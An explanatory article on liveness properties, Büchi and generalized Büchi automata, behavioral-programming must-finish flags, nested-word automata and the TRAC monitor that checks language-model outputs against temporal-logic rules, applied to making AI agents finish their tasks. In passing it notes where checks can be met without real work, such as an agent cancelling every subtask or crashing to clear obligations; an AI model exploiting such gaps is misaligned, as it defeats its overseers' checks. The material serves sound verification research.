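# Liveness properties as Büchi acceptance conditions: what automata theory says about making AI agents finish

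## What "must eventually finish" means, and how a Büchi automaton states it

A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens while a program runs, such as a message arriving, a waiting process getting its turn, or a job ending. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Leslie Lamport brought both terms into the study of programs in 1977, and they have been standard ever since in formal verification, the field that proves what programs can and cannot do. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences and accepts some of them, which makes it well suited to stating liveness properties exactly. As Mukund recounts in *Finite-state Automata on Infinite Inputs* (2009), Julius Richard Büchi introduced these machines in 1962 to show that a certain logic of infinite sequences is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure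 can tell whether any given sentence of it is true. Interest lapsed in the 1970s, after researchers found that the automata in this procedure grow too large to be practical in the worst case. It revived in the 1980s, when researchers found that they could apply the machines directly to questions about programs.

An AI agent, meaning a language model that plans, calls tools and reports back, should finish the work it accepts. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 requirements for systems of such agents: 16 for the host agent (the program that talks to the user and hands out subtasks) and 14 for the life of a single subtask. The first requirement is that every user request eventually gets a response. One failure the paper describes shows why this is awkward to check. Agent A delegates a task to agent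 B, B delegates it back to A, and so on without end. Each handoff may look legitimate on its own, and a log of any length shows two agents cooperating, but the user never gets an answer.

An agent that accepts tasks and finishes them is enough to show what such a requirement means. At each step, an observer records whether the agent accepts a task (req), finishes one (done), does both, or does neither. A step with neither counts as idle, though the agent may be working on something the observer does not record. The agent's run is the sequence of these steps. Runs are infinite unless described as finite, which is an idealization, but a natural one for a service with no planned end.

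### Three requirements that sound alike

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about runs. Its formulas combine facts such as req with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), and with operators that look ahead:

- F φ, "eventually φ": φ holds at the present step or at some later one.
- G φ, "always φ": φ holds at the present step and at every later one.
- X φ, "next φ": φ holds at the next step.
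- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first step. With these operators, "the agent finishes its work" turns out to have at least three readings. F done means that the agent finishes something, once. G(req → F done) means that whenever the agent accepts a task, a done comes at that step or later; this is the formal version of "every accepted task gets finished". GF done means that at every step there is still a done to come, so the agent finishes things infinitely often. Four runs pull the three apart:

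| Run | F done | G(req → F done) | GF done |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task ever arrives; the agent idles forever | no | yes | no |
| The agent accepts one task, finishes it, then idles forever | yes | yes | no |
| The agent finishes one task, accepts a second, then idles forever | yes | no | no |
| The agent accepts and finishes tasks over and over | yes | yes | yes |

GF done is the strongest of the three, because if done occurs infinitely often, one follows every req. It is a strange requirement for an assistant, though, since an agent that receives no requests, and so has nothing to finish, would violate it. F done is too weak, because it requires nothing after the first done. Most people have the middle formula in mind, and it is the main example from here on.

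Allegrini and colleagues write their version as AG(Req → AF Resp). A means "on every run the system can produce", so their formula is a requirement on a whole system, which meets it exactly when each of its runs satisfies the LTL formula. Their list also contains EF Resp, which holds if some run reaches a response. This is far weaker, because an agent that answers only one user in a million satisfies it.

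### What a finite record can settle

"Bad things" and "good things" are loose terms. Never finishing a task is surely a bad thing, which could make finishing look like a safety property. Alpern and Schneider (1986) settled such questions in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, using definitions they had first published in 1985. They treat a property P as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it.

P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite prefix u such that no infinite continuation of u satisfies P.

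P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps u has some infinite continuation β such that uβ satisfies P.

"Never delete the backup" is a safety property. If the agent deletes the backup at step 40, the first 40 steps prove the violation, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. "Finish every task within 100 steps of accepting it" sounds like a promise that something good will happen, but it is also a safety property, because a task still unfinished after 100 steps proves the violation. Putting a timeout on an agent therefore replaces a liveness requirement with a safety requirement. This is often sensible, but someone has to choose the limit, and a limit of 100 steps fails an agent that would have finished at step 150.

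All three formulas in the table are liveness properties, because any finite record can be extended to a run that satisfies all of them by having the agent finish a task at every step from then on. They differ in what an observer can confirm. An observer can confirm F done at the first done, because nothing later can make the formula false. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls such properties co-safety properties: every run that satisfies one has a finite prefix that guarantees it. The observer can never refute F done, because the first done could still come at the next step.

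No finite record can confirm or refute G(req → F done). The requirement holds if the record continues with a done and then idle steps forever, but fails if it continues with a req and then idle steps forever. This is true of every finite record, from the empty one before the agent has done anything to one of a billion tasks all promptly finished. The same goes for GF done. Bollig lists formulas of that form as neither safety nor co-safety, and as not even monitorable, which would require only that every record have some finite continuation that settles whether the formula holds. Monitors usually have a third verdict, "inconclusive", and for these two formulas it is the only one they could ever give.

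These definitions consider every logically possible continuation, including ones the agent could never produce. Suppose an agent accepts a task and then revokes its own credentials, so that it can no longer act. The requirement is still open under these definitions, because a done at the next step is logically possible. Bollig also defines verdicts relative to a model of the system, which exclude continuations that the model rules out. An observer who sees the revocation, and knows from the model that the agent can no longer act, can then declare the failure immediately.

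### The automaton for "every accepted task gets finished"

A Büchi automaton judges the whole infinite run. In the definition that Kupferman gives in *Automata Theory and Model Checking*, a handbook chapter, it has five parts, ⟨Σ, Q, Q₀, δ, α⟩:

- Σ, a finite alphabet. In the example it has four letters, one for each combination of req and done that a step can carry.
- Q, a finite set of states.
- Q₀ ⊆ Q, the initial states.
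- δ, a transition function, which gives for each state and letter the set of states the automaton may enter next.
- α ⊆ Q, the accepting states.

As the automaton reads a run σ₁σ₂σ₃…, it traces a path q₀q₁q₂… that starts in an initial state and obeys δ at each letter. (Textbooks also call this path a run, which would be confusing here.) Let inf(path) be the set of states that occur infinitely often on the path. The path is accepting if inf(path) ∩ α ≠ ∅, that is, if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Because Q is finite, an accepting path must keep returning to at least one particular accepting state forever. The automaton accepts a run if at least one path over that run is accepting. A common variant, the generalized Büchi condition, lists several accepting sets and requires infinitely many visits to each.

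A property is called ω-regular if some Büchi automaton expresses it. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, but Alpern and Schneider note that some Büchi automata have no equivalent LTL formula. For example, a simple automaton can express "the agent reports done at every second step, whatever it does in between", but no LTL formula can.

An automaton for G(req → F done) can be built with two states, "clear" (nothing owed) and "owed". It starts in clear, which is its only accepting state. From clear, a step with req and without done leads to owed, and every other step leaves it in clear. From owed, any step with done leads to clear, and every other step leaves it in owed. Alpern and Schneider draw nearly the same automaton for a process that asks for a shared resource and must eventually get it.

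If a run begins req, idle, done, req, done and then idles forever, the automaton goes through clear, owed, owed, clear, owed, clear and then stays in clear. It accepts the run because it visits clear, the accepting state, infinitely often. If a run begins req, done, req and then idles forever, the automaton goes through clear, owed, clear, owed and then stays in owed. It rejects this run because it visits clear only twice. The rejection depends on the idling never ending, so the agent didn't fail at any particular idle step.

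The acceptance condition also sets no deadline. If an agent takes one step to finish its first task, two for the second, four for the third, and keeps doubling, it still returns to the clear state infinitely often. The automaton therefore accepts its run, even though a user might find the growing delays unacceptable.

The automaton for GF done has the same two states and differs in one of its eight transitions. An idle step from the accepting state now leads to the other state instead of back to the accepting one. An agent that owes nothing can therefore idle forever under the earlier automaton, but it has to keep producing under this one.

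The two-state machine relies on there being one request for each service, a weakness Alpern and Schneider point out in their version. The run req, req, done followed by idling satisfies G(req → F done), even though, counting each request as a separate task, the agent has one left to finish. A larger automaton can keep track of open tasks if there are at most ten, but no finite automaton can do so if there is no limit, because a finite set of states cannot hold an unbounded count. In practice, we can fix this by giving each task its own req and done facts.

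### When the run stops

"Infinitely often" has no meaning for a finite run, and Bollig's notes don't define acceptance for one. But agents do stop when they crash, run out of budget, or announce success and exit.

Alpern and Schneider make a stopped run infinite by repeating its final state forever, because they treat a terminated program as one whose state no longer changes. If an agent accepts a task, idles for two steps and crashes, the idle step repeats forever, the automaton stays in owed, and the run fails. If the agent exits right after a done, the automaton stays in clear and the run passes, so an agent may stop at any point where it has no unfinished task.

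Other conventions give different verdicts on the same log. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that monitoring should treat the behavior as infinite and only the observation as finite. The crashed agent's log is then a prefix, and the requirement remains undecided. This reading fits when the observer has stopped looking, and the earlier one fits when the agent has stopped, but a log file alone does not always show which happened. Judging only infinite runs is a bad option, because an agent could then meet every obligation by crashing.

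In Alpern and Schneider's setting the letters describe program states, which persist, but in the running example done is more like an event. The way a finite run is padded to make it infinite can therefore change whether a formula holds. Suppose the finite run is req, done. If the last step is repeated literally, the agent finishes tasks forever and satisfies GF done, which makes no sense for a program that has exited. If idle steps are appended instead, GF done fails. For G(req → F done), the two ways of padding always agree. If the last step contains done, the automaton stays in clear under both; if it contains req alone, the automaton stays in owed under both; and if it is idle, the two paddings are identical.

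### Reading safety and liveness off the diagram

In 1986, Alpern and Schneider turned the two definitions into tests on the automaton. The tests apply to deterministic automata, which have one initial state and at most one next state for each state and letter.

The automaton specifies a safety property if every cycle in it contains an accepting state. An infinite path must keep going round cycles, so it keeps visiting accepting states, and a run can be rejected only by hitting a missing transition, which happens at a definite step. The automaton specifies a liveness property if every state has a transition for every letter and a path to an accepting state. After any finite input, some continuation then takes the automaton to an accepting state, and from there to another, indefinitely, so no finite input rules out acceptance.

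The two-state machine passes the liveness test because both states have transitions on all four letters and a done leads from either state to clear. It fails the safety test because the loop at owed contains no accepting state. That failure does not rule out that another diagram for the same property would pass. We can settle the question by deleting every state that cannot reach an accepting state (here there are none), making all remaining states accepting, and checking whether the machine still accepts the same runs. For a safety property, it does. Here the altered machine accepts every run and the original does not, so G(req → F done) is not a safety property.

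Deciding whether a Büchi automaton specifies a liveness property gets much harder when the automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that a state may have several successors on the same letter. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

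Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness. For example, "p until q" is irreparably violated if p fails before q arrives, but it also requires q to arrive eventually. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their first proof used topology and covered all properties. The 1986 proof covers only those with a deterministic Büchi automaton, but it constructs both parts. Amjad and colleagues have since proved the general theorem in a different way and checked their proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

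"Finish every accepted task, and never delete the backup" is an example of this construction. It needs a third fact, del, which is true at any step that deletes the backup. The automaton is the two-state machine without its transitions on del steps, so after a deletion it has no transition to take and rejects the run.

We get the safety part by deleting the states from which no accepting state is reachable (again there are none) and making all the others accepting. The automaton now accepts a run that stays in owed forever, and rejects only if a del occurs. The result is G ¬del, "never delete the backup".

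To get the liveness part, we add a new accepting state to the original machine. The new state loops to itself on every letter, and every missing transition now leads to it. A run with a del therefore stays in the new state and is accepted, while a run without one must still return to clear infinitely often to be accepted. The resulting property is F del ∨ G(req → F done), meaning that the agent deletes the backup at some point or finishes every accepted task.

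That second part looks odd, since an agent that has destroyed the backup satisfies it without finishing its tasks. The conjunction is unaffected, because the safety part already excludes those runs. The decomposition is not unique, and splitting the property into G ¬del and plain G(req → F done) would work equally well. The construction gives the weakest liveness part that works. With either split, finite evidence of a violation can only be evidence against the safety part. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) expresses this by saying that the live part has no bad prefixes. A monitor can therefore detect from the log alone that this agent deleted the backup, but not that it neglected a task.

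The split also affects how one would prove that an agent complies. For a safety property, it is enough to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For a liveness property, Alpern and Schneider look for groups of connected states with no accepting state among them, which in the two-state machine is just the loop at owed. The prover must supply a whole number that falls with every step the program spends in such a group and that cannot be zero while the program is still there. For an agent with a fixed plan, the number of plan steps remaining will do. An agent that may rewrite its plan halfway has no obvious number of this kind, because it can add work as fast as it removes it. A step budget falls with every step, but it can reach zero with the task still open, so the proof fails.

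### Why deterministic automata are weaker

Every nondeterministic finite automaton on finite words has a deterministic equivalent, but some nondeterministic Büchi automata have none. In the running example, the automaton above is deterministic and recognizes G(req → F done), but no deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes its negation, F(req ∧ G ¬done), which means "the agent accepts some task and nothing is ever done after that".

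A simple nondeterministic automaton recognizes this stalling property. It has a state "wait", which loops on every letter, and an accepting state "stuck". On a step with req and without done, the automaton may either stay in wait or move to stuck. It then loops in stuck as long as no done occurs, and has no transition from stuck on a done. If the agent stalls, the path that moves to stuck at a req that no done ever follows is accepting, and one accepting path is enough for the automaton to accept. This is usually described as the automaton guessing which task the agent will abandon.

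Suppose a deterministic automaton D accepted exactly the stalling runs. A run with a req followed by idle steps forever stalls, so D must visit an accepting state after some finite number of idle steps. If the run instead continues from that point with done, req and then idle steps forever, it still stalls, so D must visit an accepting state again after the second req. Repeating this change forever produces a run on which D visits accepting states infinitely often, so D accepts it. But a done follows every req on this run, so the agent never stalls, and D should have rejected it. Kupferman and Mukund give essentially the same argument for "the letter a occurs only finitely often". The argument needs determinism because D's path over the shared beginning must stay the same when the continuation changes, so that the visits add up along a single path. A nondeterministic automaton may accept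 each of these stalling runs along a different path, so its visits need not add up along any one of them.

Both authors also state that deterministic Büchi automata express exactly the properties of the form "infinitely many prefixes of the run belong to R", where R is a set of finite sequences that an ordinary finite automaton recognizes. For G(req → F done), R is the set of finite sequences that end with no request outstanding. An agent meets the requirement if it has no outstanding requests at infinitely many points in its run. Stalling has no such description, because an agent stalls when its run has only finitely many such points.

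This matters to anyone who wants to run an automaton alongside an agent. A program can easily track the current state of a deterministic automaton. For a nondeterministic one, it can track the set of states the automaton might be in, but this set does not determine whether the automaton accepts. With the stalling automaton, the set contains stuck infinitely often both when the agent abandons a task and when it keeps accepting and finishing tasks forever. Kupferman shows that deterministic automata can express all ω-regular properties if they use a richer acceptance condition called a Rabin condition. This condition consists of pairs of state sets, and a path is accepting if, for some pair, it visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often.

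### Markov chains, decision processes and policies

When chance plays a part, we can also ask how likely an agent is to satisfy a requirement. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability P(s′ | s) of moving from each state s to each state s′ at the next step; these probabilities depend only on the present state. In a Markov decision process, an agent also picks an action a at each step, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) depend on both the state and the action. The agent picks actions by a rule called a policy, which is usually learned. Fixing a policy leaves a Markov chain, though if the policy uses memory of earlier steps, the chain's states must include that memory. If each state is labeled with the facts that hold there, every path through the chain becomes a run that an automaton can accept or reject. Suppose an agent with an open task has a 1 percent chance of finishing it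 at each step, independently of the past. The chance that the task is still unfinished after 500 steps is below 1 percent, and the chance that it stays unfinished forever is zero. The agent therefore satisfies G(req → F done) with probability one, although not every run satisfies it, because a run that stalls forever is still possible.

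## Several obligations at once: the must-finish flag in behavioral programming

The two-state automaton for G(req → F done) tracks one kind of task. An agent that answers questions and also fixes bugs can have both kinds open at once, and it must eventually finish both. Behavioral programming faces the same problem because it builds software out of separately written requirements, and one run of the program must satisfy all of them.

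### Programs made of scenarios

A behavioral program consists of behavior threads, or b-threads, each describing one scenario that should or should not happen. Harel, Lampert and colleagues (2011) explain in *Model-Checking Behavioral Programs* how b-threads work together. Every b-thread runs until it reaches a synchronization point, where it waits for the others and declares which events it requests, which it merely waits for, and which it blocks. A central mechanism goes through the b-threads in order of priority and triggers the first requested event that no b-thread blocks. The b-threads that requested or waited for this event then run to their next synchronization point, while the rest stay where they are.

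Their worked example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe. One b-thread blocks moves on occupied squares, another enforces turns, and others request moves. Whenever their checking tool found a game the program would lose, they added a b-thread with a new tactic or changed a priority, without editing the existing b-threads.

Blocking makes safety requirements easy to enforce. If a b-thread blocks "delete the backup" at every synchronization point, that event never happens, whatever the other b-threads do. Requests don't enforce liveness in the same way, because a requested event may never be selected. Suppose one b-thread always requests "check messages", and another, with lower priority, requests "done" whenever a task is open. The mechanism then picks "check messages" at every step, and the task stays open forever although nothing blocks "done".

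Harel and colleagues let b-threads mark states of the program as "hot". Their tool then looks for a cycle made up only of hot states, since a program that goes round such a cycle forever never cools down. A later paper, *Verification of liveness and safety properties*, defines violations for specific components of the program: a scenario may stay in a hot state for a finite time but not forever. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (2024) introduces the must-finish flag, which marks states where a b-thread still has something to complete, and uses it to run programs as well as to check them. For the running example, the b-thread looks like this in pseudocode:

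```
repeat forever:
    sync(waitFor = req)
    sync(waitFor = done, mustFinish = true)
```

The agent owes nothing at the first synchronization point. After a req, the b-thread stays at the second point, with its flag set, until a done arrives. The two points correspond to the "clear" and "owed" states of the two-state automaton. The b-thread never requests done and does none of the work, so a programmer can add the requirement without changing the code that carries out tasks. For a second kind of task, the programmer adds a second b-thread with its own events. A run is live if no b-thread stays in must-finish states forever.

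Whether a requirement is a liveness property can depend on which part of the run it covers. "A done follows every req" is a liveness property if it covers the whole run. If it covers only the part between a login and the next logout, it is a safety property, because a logout that arrives while a req still has no done proves the violation.

*Adding liveness to behavioral programming* (2025), a journal paper on the same idiom, shows how the idiom can directly represent common patterns of requirements. It also reports a user study, which found positive outcomes, particularly a closer match between a program's components and its requirements. This match helps the people who write and maintain the program, but whether the program finishes its tasks still depends on how it picks events.

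### One accepting set for each obligation

The agent has two task types, A and B, with events req_A, done_A, req_B and done_B. Running the two-state automaton for each type side by side gives four combined states, named after what the agent owes: nothing, A, B, or both.

No choice of accepting states among these four gives the right requirement. If "nothing" is the only accepting state, the automaton rejects the run of an agent that always takes on a new task of one type before finishing its task of the other. Such an agent may finish every task within three steps, but it always has a task open. Program-wide hot states have the same problem, because if each b-thread marks the program hot while its own task is open, this agent stays in a cycle of hot states. If "A" and "B" are also accepting, the automaton accepts the run of an agent that abandons one B task and keeps finishing A tasks, since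 that agent returns to state "B" infinitely often.

A generalized Büchi automaton solves this with several accepting sets α₁, …, α_k. A path is accepting if inf(path) ∩ α_i ≠ ∅ for every i, where inf(path) is the set of states that occur infinitely often. The path must therefore visit each set infinitely often, but it can visit them at different times. In the example, α_A = {nothing, B} contains the states where no A task is open, and α_B = {nothing, A} contains those where no B task is open. The translation from a behavioral program likewise gives each b-thread one accepting set, consisting of the combined states in which its must-finish flag is off.

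Generalized automata are no more expressive than ordinary ones. The standard conversion makes k copies of the automaton and uses a counter to record which set the path must visit next:

- The new states are pairs (q, i), where q is an old state and i runs from 1 to k. The path starts in an old initial state with i = 1.
- The first component moves exactly as before.
- The counter stays at i if q is outside α_i. If q is in α_i, the counter moves on to i + 1 at the next step, or from k back to 1.
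- The accepting states are the pairs (q, 1) with q in α₁.

If a path visits these accepting states infinitely often, the counter completes infinitely many cycles, so the path visits every set infinitely often. Conversely, if the original path visits every set infinitely often, the counter never gets stuck, and the new path is accepting.

For the busy agent, with A as the first set, the conversion gives this path:

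| Event | Agent owes | Counter is at | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | nothing | A | yes |
| req_A | A | B | no |
| req_B | both | A | no |
| done_A | B | A | yes |
| req_A | both | B | no |
| done_B | A | B | no |
| req_B | both | A | no |
| done_A | B | A | yes |

The last four events repeat forever, so the path keeps returning to an accepting state and the automaton accepts the run. For the agent that abandons a B task, the counter reaches B and stays there, so the automaton rejects the run.

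The conversion turns an automaton with n states and k accepting sets into one with n × k states, here 4 × 2 = 8. Combining the obligations multiplies the number of states by a much larger factor. With ten task types, the combined automaton has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the conversion multiplies that by ten, to 10,240. The conversion keeps a deterministic automaton deterministic, so a program still needs to track only one state at a time.

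### Making the program choose well

The usual rule for picking events depends only on the current step, so it can lead the program into a trap. Suppose another b-thread blocks done after a logout, and the mechanism can choose either logout or done while a task is open. Choosing logout breaks no rule at that step, but the task can never finish afterwards. The first execution method in the 2024 paper translates the program into a Büchi automaton, where such traps show up as states that no accepting path passes through.

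Avoiding traps isn't enough, because the program that always checks its messages never enters one but also never finishes anything. The mechanism also has to make progress, for instance by taking a shortest path to the set the counter is on, then to the next set, and so on. That works if the program chooses every event. If users choose some of them, the program needs a strategy that succeeds whatever they do, which is harder to find than one good path.

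The number of combined states can also become unmanageable. Harel and colleagues tested their tool on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which people around a table share forks with their neighbors. In the deadlock-free version, the tool explored 80 states for four philosophers, 728 for six and 531,440 for twelve. The last search took 342 seconds with their unoptimized prototype.

The second execution method treats the program as a Markov decision process. Each state combines the states of the b-threads, each action picks an event, and the must-finish flags determine the rewards. A learning algorithm can then search for a good policy. Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy with a neural network, which avoids listing all the states, and the 2025 paper presents this as the option that scales to large programs. The paper also includes a formal analysis of the method. But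 a guarantee for an optimal policy may not hold for a network that only approximates it, a problem that an exhaustive search of the automaton avoids.

### What a published list asks for

People wrote liveness requirements for software agents long before language models. Gaia, a method for designing systems of agents, uses liveness expressions to describe each role. *Requirements, Formal Verification and Model transformations of an Agent-based System* (2015) lists the operators for these expressions, including x^ω for "x occurs indefinitely often" and one for interleaving two activities. In this notation, (accept.finish)^ω describes a role that accepts and finishes tasks forever, so, like GF done, it can be satisfied only if new tasks keep arriving.

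The list by Allegrini and colleagues consists mostly of conditional requirements, which fit an assistant better. Of their 30 requirements, 15 contain AF, "eventually, on every run". They classify twelve of these as liveness, one as completeness and two as fairness, but the formulas all have much the same shape. Since AG(p → AF q) holds exactly when every run satisfies G(p → F q), they translate into automata as follows:

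| Requirement | Condition on each run | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The host agent responds to every request and clarifies its intent | G(p → F q) for each | One accepting set each |
| It turns a clarified intent into a plan, and combines the results once all are in | G(p → F q) for each | One accepting set each |
| It invokes every subtask in a plan | G(p → F qᵢ) for every subtask i | Generalized, one set per subtask |
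| Every invoked subtask produces a result | G(p → F q) for each subtask | Generalized, one set per subtask |
| Every request leads to a plan or a clarification | G(p → F q) | One accepting set |
| Other agents and tools respond to every call | G(p → F q) for each kind of call | One accepting set each |
| A created subtask ends as completed, error or canceled | G(p → F q) | One accepting set |
| A subtask moves on from the ready, dispatching and fallback states | G(p → F q) for each | One accepting set each |
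| A subtask whose dependencies are satisfied becomes ready | G(p → F q) | One accepting set |
| A subtask does not wait for its dependencies forever | GF(not waiting) | One accepting set |

The last entry corresponds to a must-finish flag on only the waiting state. Its published form is "if the subtask is waiting, it eventually stops waiting". This is equivalent to GF(not waiting), because a subtask that isn't waiting already satisfies "eventually not waiting".

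Two other requirements use EF, which means "on some run, eventually". No acceptance condition can express them, because they concern which runs exist, not what happens on any one run. An ordinary search for a reachable state can check them. Both are also worded more strongly than their formulas. It should "always" be possible to reach a reply, but EF Resp requires this only from the start state. AG EF Resp would require it from every reachable state.

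A verifier can check these requirements one at a time, since a system that meets each of them meets them all. Generalized acceptance is most useful when something has to produce a run that meets them all together, as the execution mechanism of a behavioral program must.

The two fairness requirements can also serve as assumptions, and Allegrini and colleagues describe fairness as an assumption that keeps unresponsive outsiders from blocking the host agent. The requirement then becomes "if other agents and tools always respond, the agent finishes its tasks". No deterministic Büchi automaton can express this, because it would have to accept runs in which some call goes unanswered forever, and deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognize that kind of stalling. A deterministic Rabin automaton can express it, using one pair of state sets for the agent finishing its work and one for each kind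 of call that might go unanswered.

Some of these requirements are also weaker than they sound. An agent that cancels every subtask satisfies the requirement that subtasks end, because "canceled" counts as an end. Requiring a subtask to leave each intermediate state promptly also doesn't guarantee that it ends. A subtask could fail, be scheduled for a retry, dispatched and started, then fail again, and repeat this cycle forever. Ruling this out requires a limit on retries or some reason to believe that one will eventually succeed.

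### Finding the loop

The endless retry is a cycle in the graph of the system's states, and nested depth-first search is a standard algorithm for finding such cycles. To check a requirement, a tool usually combines the system with an automaton for the requirement's negation and looks for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting state. The outer search explores the graph. Whenever it is about to backtrack from an accepting state, an inner search looks for a path from that state back to itself. The inner searches share one record of visited states, so the whole procedure visits each state at most twice. If it finds a cycle, the tool can show the programmer the cycle and a path to it. The algorithm is called nested because one search runs inside another, and this nesting doesn't change which runs an automaton accepts.

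The tool that Harel and colleagues built uses a similar search to find cycles of hot states. It can also ignore cycles that are unfair to chosen events, so whether it reports the retry loop depends on the kind of fairness assumed. Suppose the system can either retry or give up after each failure, and always retries. Under strong fairness, the tool discards any cycle on which giving up is possible somewhere but never happens, so it ignores the retry loop and reports no violation. Under weak fairness, it discards such a cycle only if giving up is possible at every state on it. The tool reports the retry loop in this case because giving up is possible only after a failure. Strong fairness would be the wrong assumption for an agent that prefers to retry every time.

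### Subtasks that spawn subtasks

So far the number of obligations has been fixed in advance. But an agent that delegates work to a subagent, which may delegate part of it again, can have an unfinished task at every level of delegation. Suppose the parent accepts a task and delegates part of it, the subagent accepts that part, finishes it and returns, and the parent then idles forever. The original two-state automaton moves to the clear state on the subagent's done event and accepts the run, although the parent never finished its own task.

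To classify the run correctly, an automaton has to store whether the parent had an unmet obligation when it delegated. That takes one bit for every open level, or 1,024 combinations for ten levels, and no finite number of states is enough if the depth has no limit. *Adding Nesting Structure to Words* (Alur and Madhusudan, 2006) handles this by making the matching between calls and returns part of the input. A nested word is a sequence of letters with non-crossing links from calls to their returns. A nested-word automaton reads the letters from left to right, and at a return, its next state may depend on both its current state and its state just before the matching call.

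One of their examples needs almost no change to fit the agent. It requires that within each procedure, leaving aside the procedures it calls, a read follows every write. They describe the initial state as having no pending obligations. If we replace writes with req and reads with done, the automaton works as follows:

- Within a level, req leads to owed and done leads to clear.
- At a call, the automaton goes to clear, because the subagent starts with nothing owed.
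- At a return from clear, it goes back to the state it was in before the call.
- At a return from owed, it rejects, because the subagent has left a task unfinished.

In the run above, the automaton is in the owed state when the parent delegates. It switches to clear for the subagent, moves to owed when the subagent accepts its task, and goes back to clear when the subagent finishes. The return takes it back to owed, where it stays while the parent idles. Two working states, plus one for rejection, are enough for any depth because the links provide the rest of the memory. Software that follows a live log has to store one earlier state for each open call, so its memory still grows with the depth.

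Alur and Madhusudan define acceptance for finite nested words by the final state. *On the Expressive Power of 2-Stack Visibly Pushdown Automata* (2008) extends nested-word automata to infinite runs with Büchi acceptance, in a version that allows several separate systems of calls and returns. It also proves that every generalized Büchi automaton of this kind has an equivalent with one accepting set. *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words*, by Alur, Arenas and colleagues, provides extensions of LTL for stating such requirements as formulas. One of them has a "within" operator that evaluates a formula on only part of the run.

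Making `clear` the accepting state of the automaton above gives the wrong result on some infinite runs, because a call may never return. If agents A and B delegate a task back and forth forever, each new call takes the automaton to `clear`. It therefore visits `clear` infinitely often and accepts the run, even though neither agent finishes anything.

A nondeterministic automaton can avoid this by choosing at each call whether to treat it as one that will return. It may choose "will not return" only if the caller has no pending obligations. If it chooses "will return", it visits no accepting state until the call returns. In the delegation loop, every caller's task is still pending, so the automaton must choose "will return" each time. Because no call ever returns, it rejects the run.

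## Watching for a promised action: the TRAC monitor for language models

The automata and b-threads above read events such as req and done directly. A language model produces text, so someone has to decide which text counts as accepting a task and which counts as finishing one. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) present TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a family of algorithms in which a labeling function turns the text into facts and a monitor checks those facts against rules written in LTL. TRAC needs the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights or code, so a company can use it on a model that it only rents.

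One of their examples is the rule "If a valid invoice is received it must eventually be paid". The payment counts whether it comes at once or months later. If req stands for a valid invoice and done for its payment, the rule is G(req → F done). TRAC can track this rule but can never reach a verdict on it.

### Three verdicts and formula progression

After each step, TRAC gives one of three verdicts on a rule:

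- Satisfied: every infinite continuation of the run so far satisfies the rule.
- Violated: every infinite continuation violates it.
- Not violated or satisfied yet: some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

This is three-valued LTL, or LTL₃, which Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced in 2006. It uses ordinary LTL formulas and changes only how they apply to a finite record.

TRAC computes the verdicts by formula progression. After each step, it replaces the rule with a new formula that states what the rest of the run must satisfy. Write prg(φ) for the result of progressing φ over one step:

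- A fact such as done becomes True if it holds at this step and False if it doesn't.
- For "not", "and" and "or", TRAC progresses the parts and puts them back together.
- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes prg(φ) ∨ F φ, because φ must hold either now or later.
- G φ becomes prg(φ) ∧ G φ, because φ must hold both now and later.
- φ U ψ becomes prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

If the new formula is True, the verdict is "satisfied". If it is False, the verdict is "violated". Anything else means "not yet".

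Let R be the invoice rule, written as G(¬req ∨ F done). Suppose an invoice arrives at step 1, nothing happens at step 2, the agent pays at step 3, and another invoice arrives at step 4:

| Step | Facts | After progression | Simplified | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | req | (False ∨ F done) ∧ R | F done ∧ R | not yet |
| 2 | none | F done ∧ (True ∨ F done) ∧ R | F done ∧ R | not yet |
| 3 | done | True ∧ (True ∨ True) ∧ R | R | not yet |
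| 4 | req | (False ∨ F done) ∧ R | F done ∧ R | not yet |

The only formulas that ever appear are R and F done ∧ R. From either one, a step with done leads to R, a step with only req leads to F done ∧ R, and an idle step changes nothing. They correspond to the automaton's clear and owed states, respectively. Neither ever simplifies to True or False, because no finite record can confirm or refute the rule. The verdict therefore stays "not yet" however long the agent runs, whether it has paid every invoice or none.

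The leftover formula is more informative than the verdict because it shows whether a payment is outstanding. TRAC also keeps a witness, which lists each step that changed the formula, with that step's input and output, so an operator can look up when the unpaid invoice arrived. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression to automata partly because people can read the leftover formula, and partly because an operator can add or remove rules without building a new automaton.

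GF done doesn't have this advantage, because it progresses to a formula equivalent to itself after every step, whatever the agent does. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* uses the same property, stated as "infinitely many a's", to show that the remaining requirement can stay the same forever even though an automaton needs two states to recognize the property.

### Getting the right verdict from progression

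The simplification shown in the "simplified" column affects when TRAC can report a result. If a rule is F done and the agent finishes a task, progression gives True ∨ F done, which TRAC has to simplify to True before it can report that the rule is satisfied. Basic logic is not always enough for this. "X done ∨ X ¬done" holds on every run, but a simplifier that has no rules for temporal operators can't reduce it to True until one step later, when the formula has become "done ∨ ¬done".

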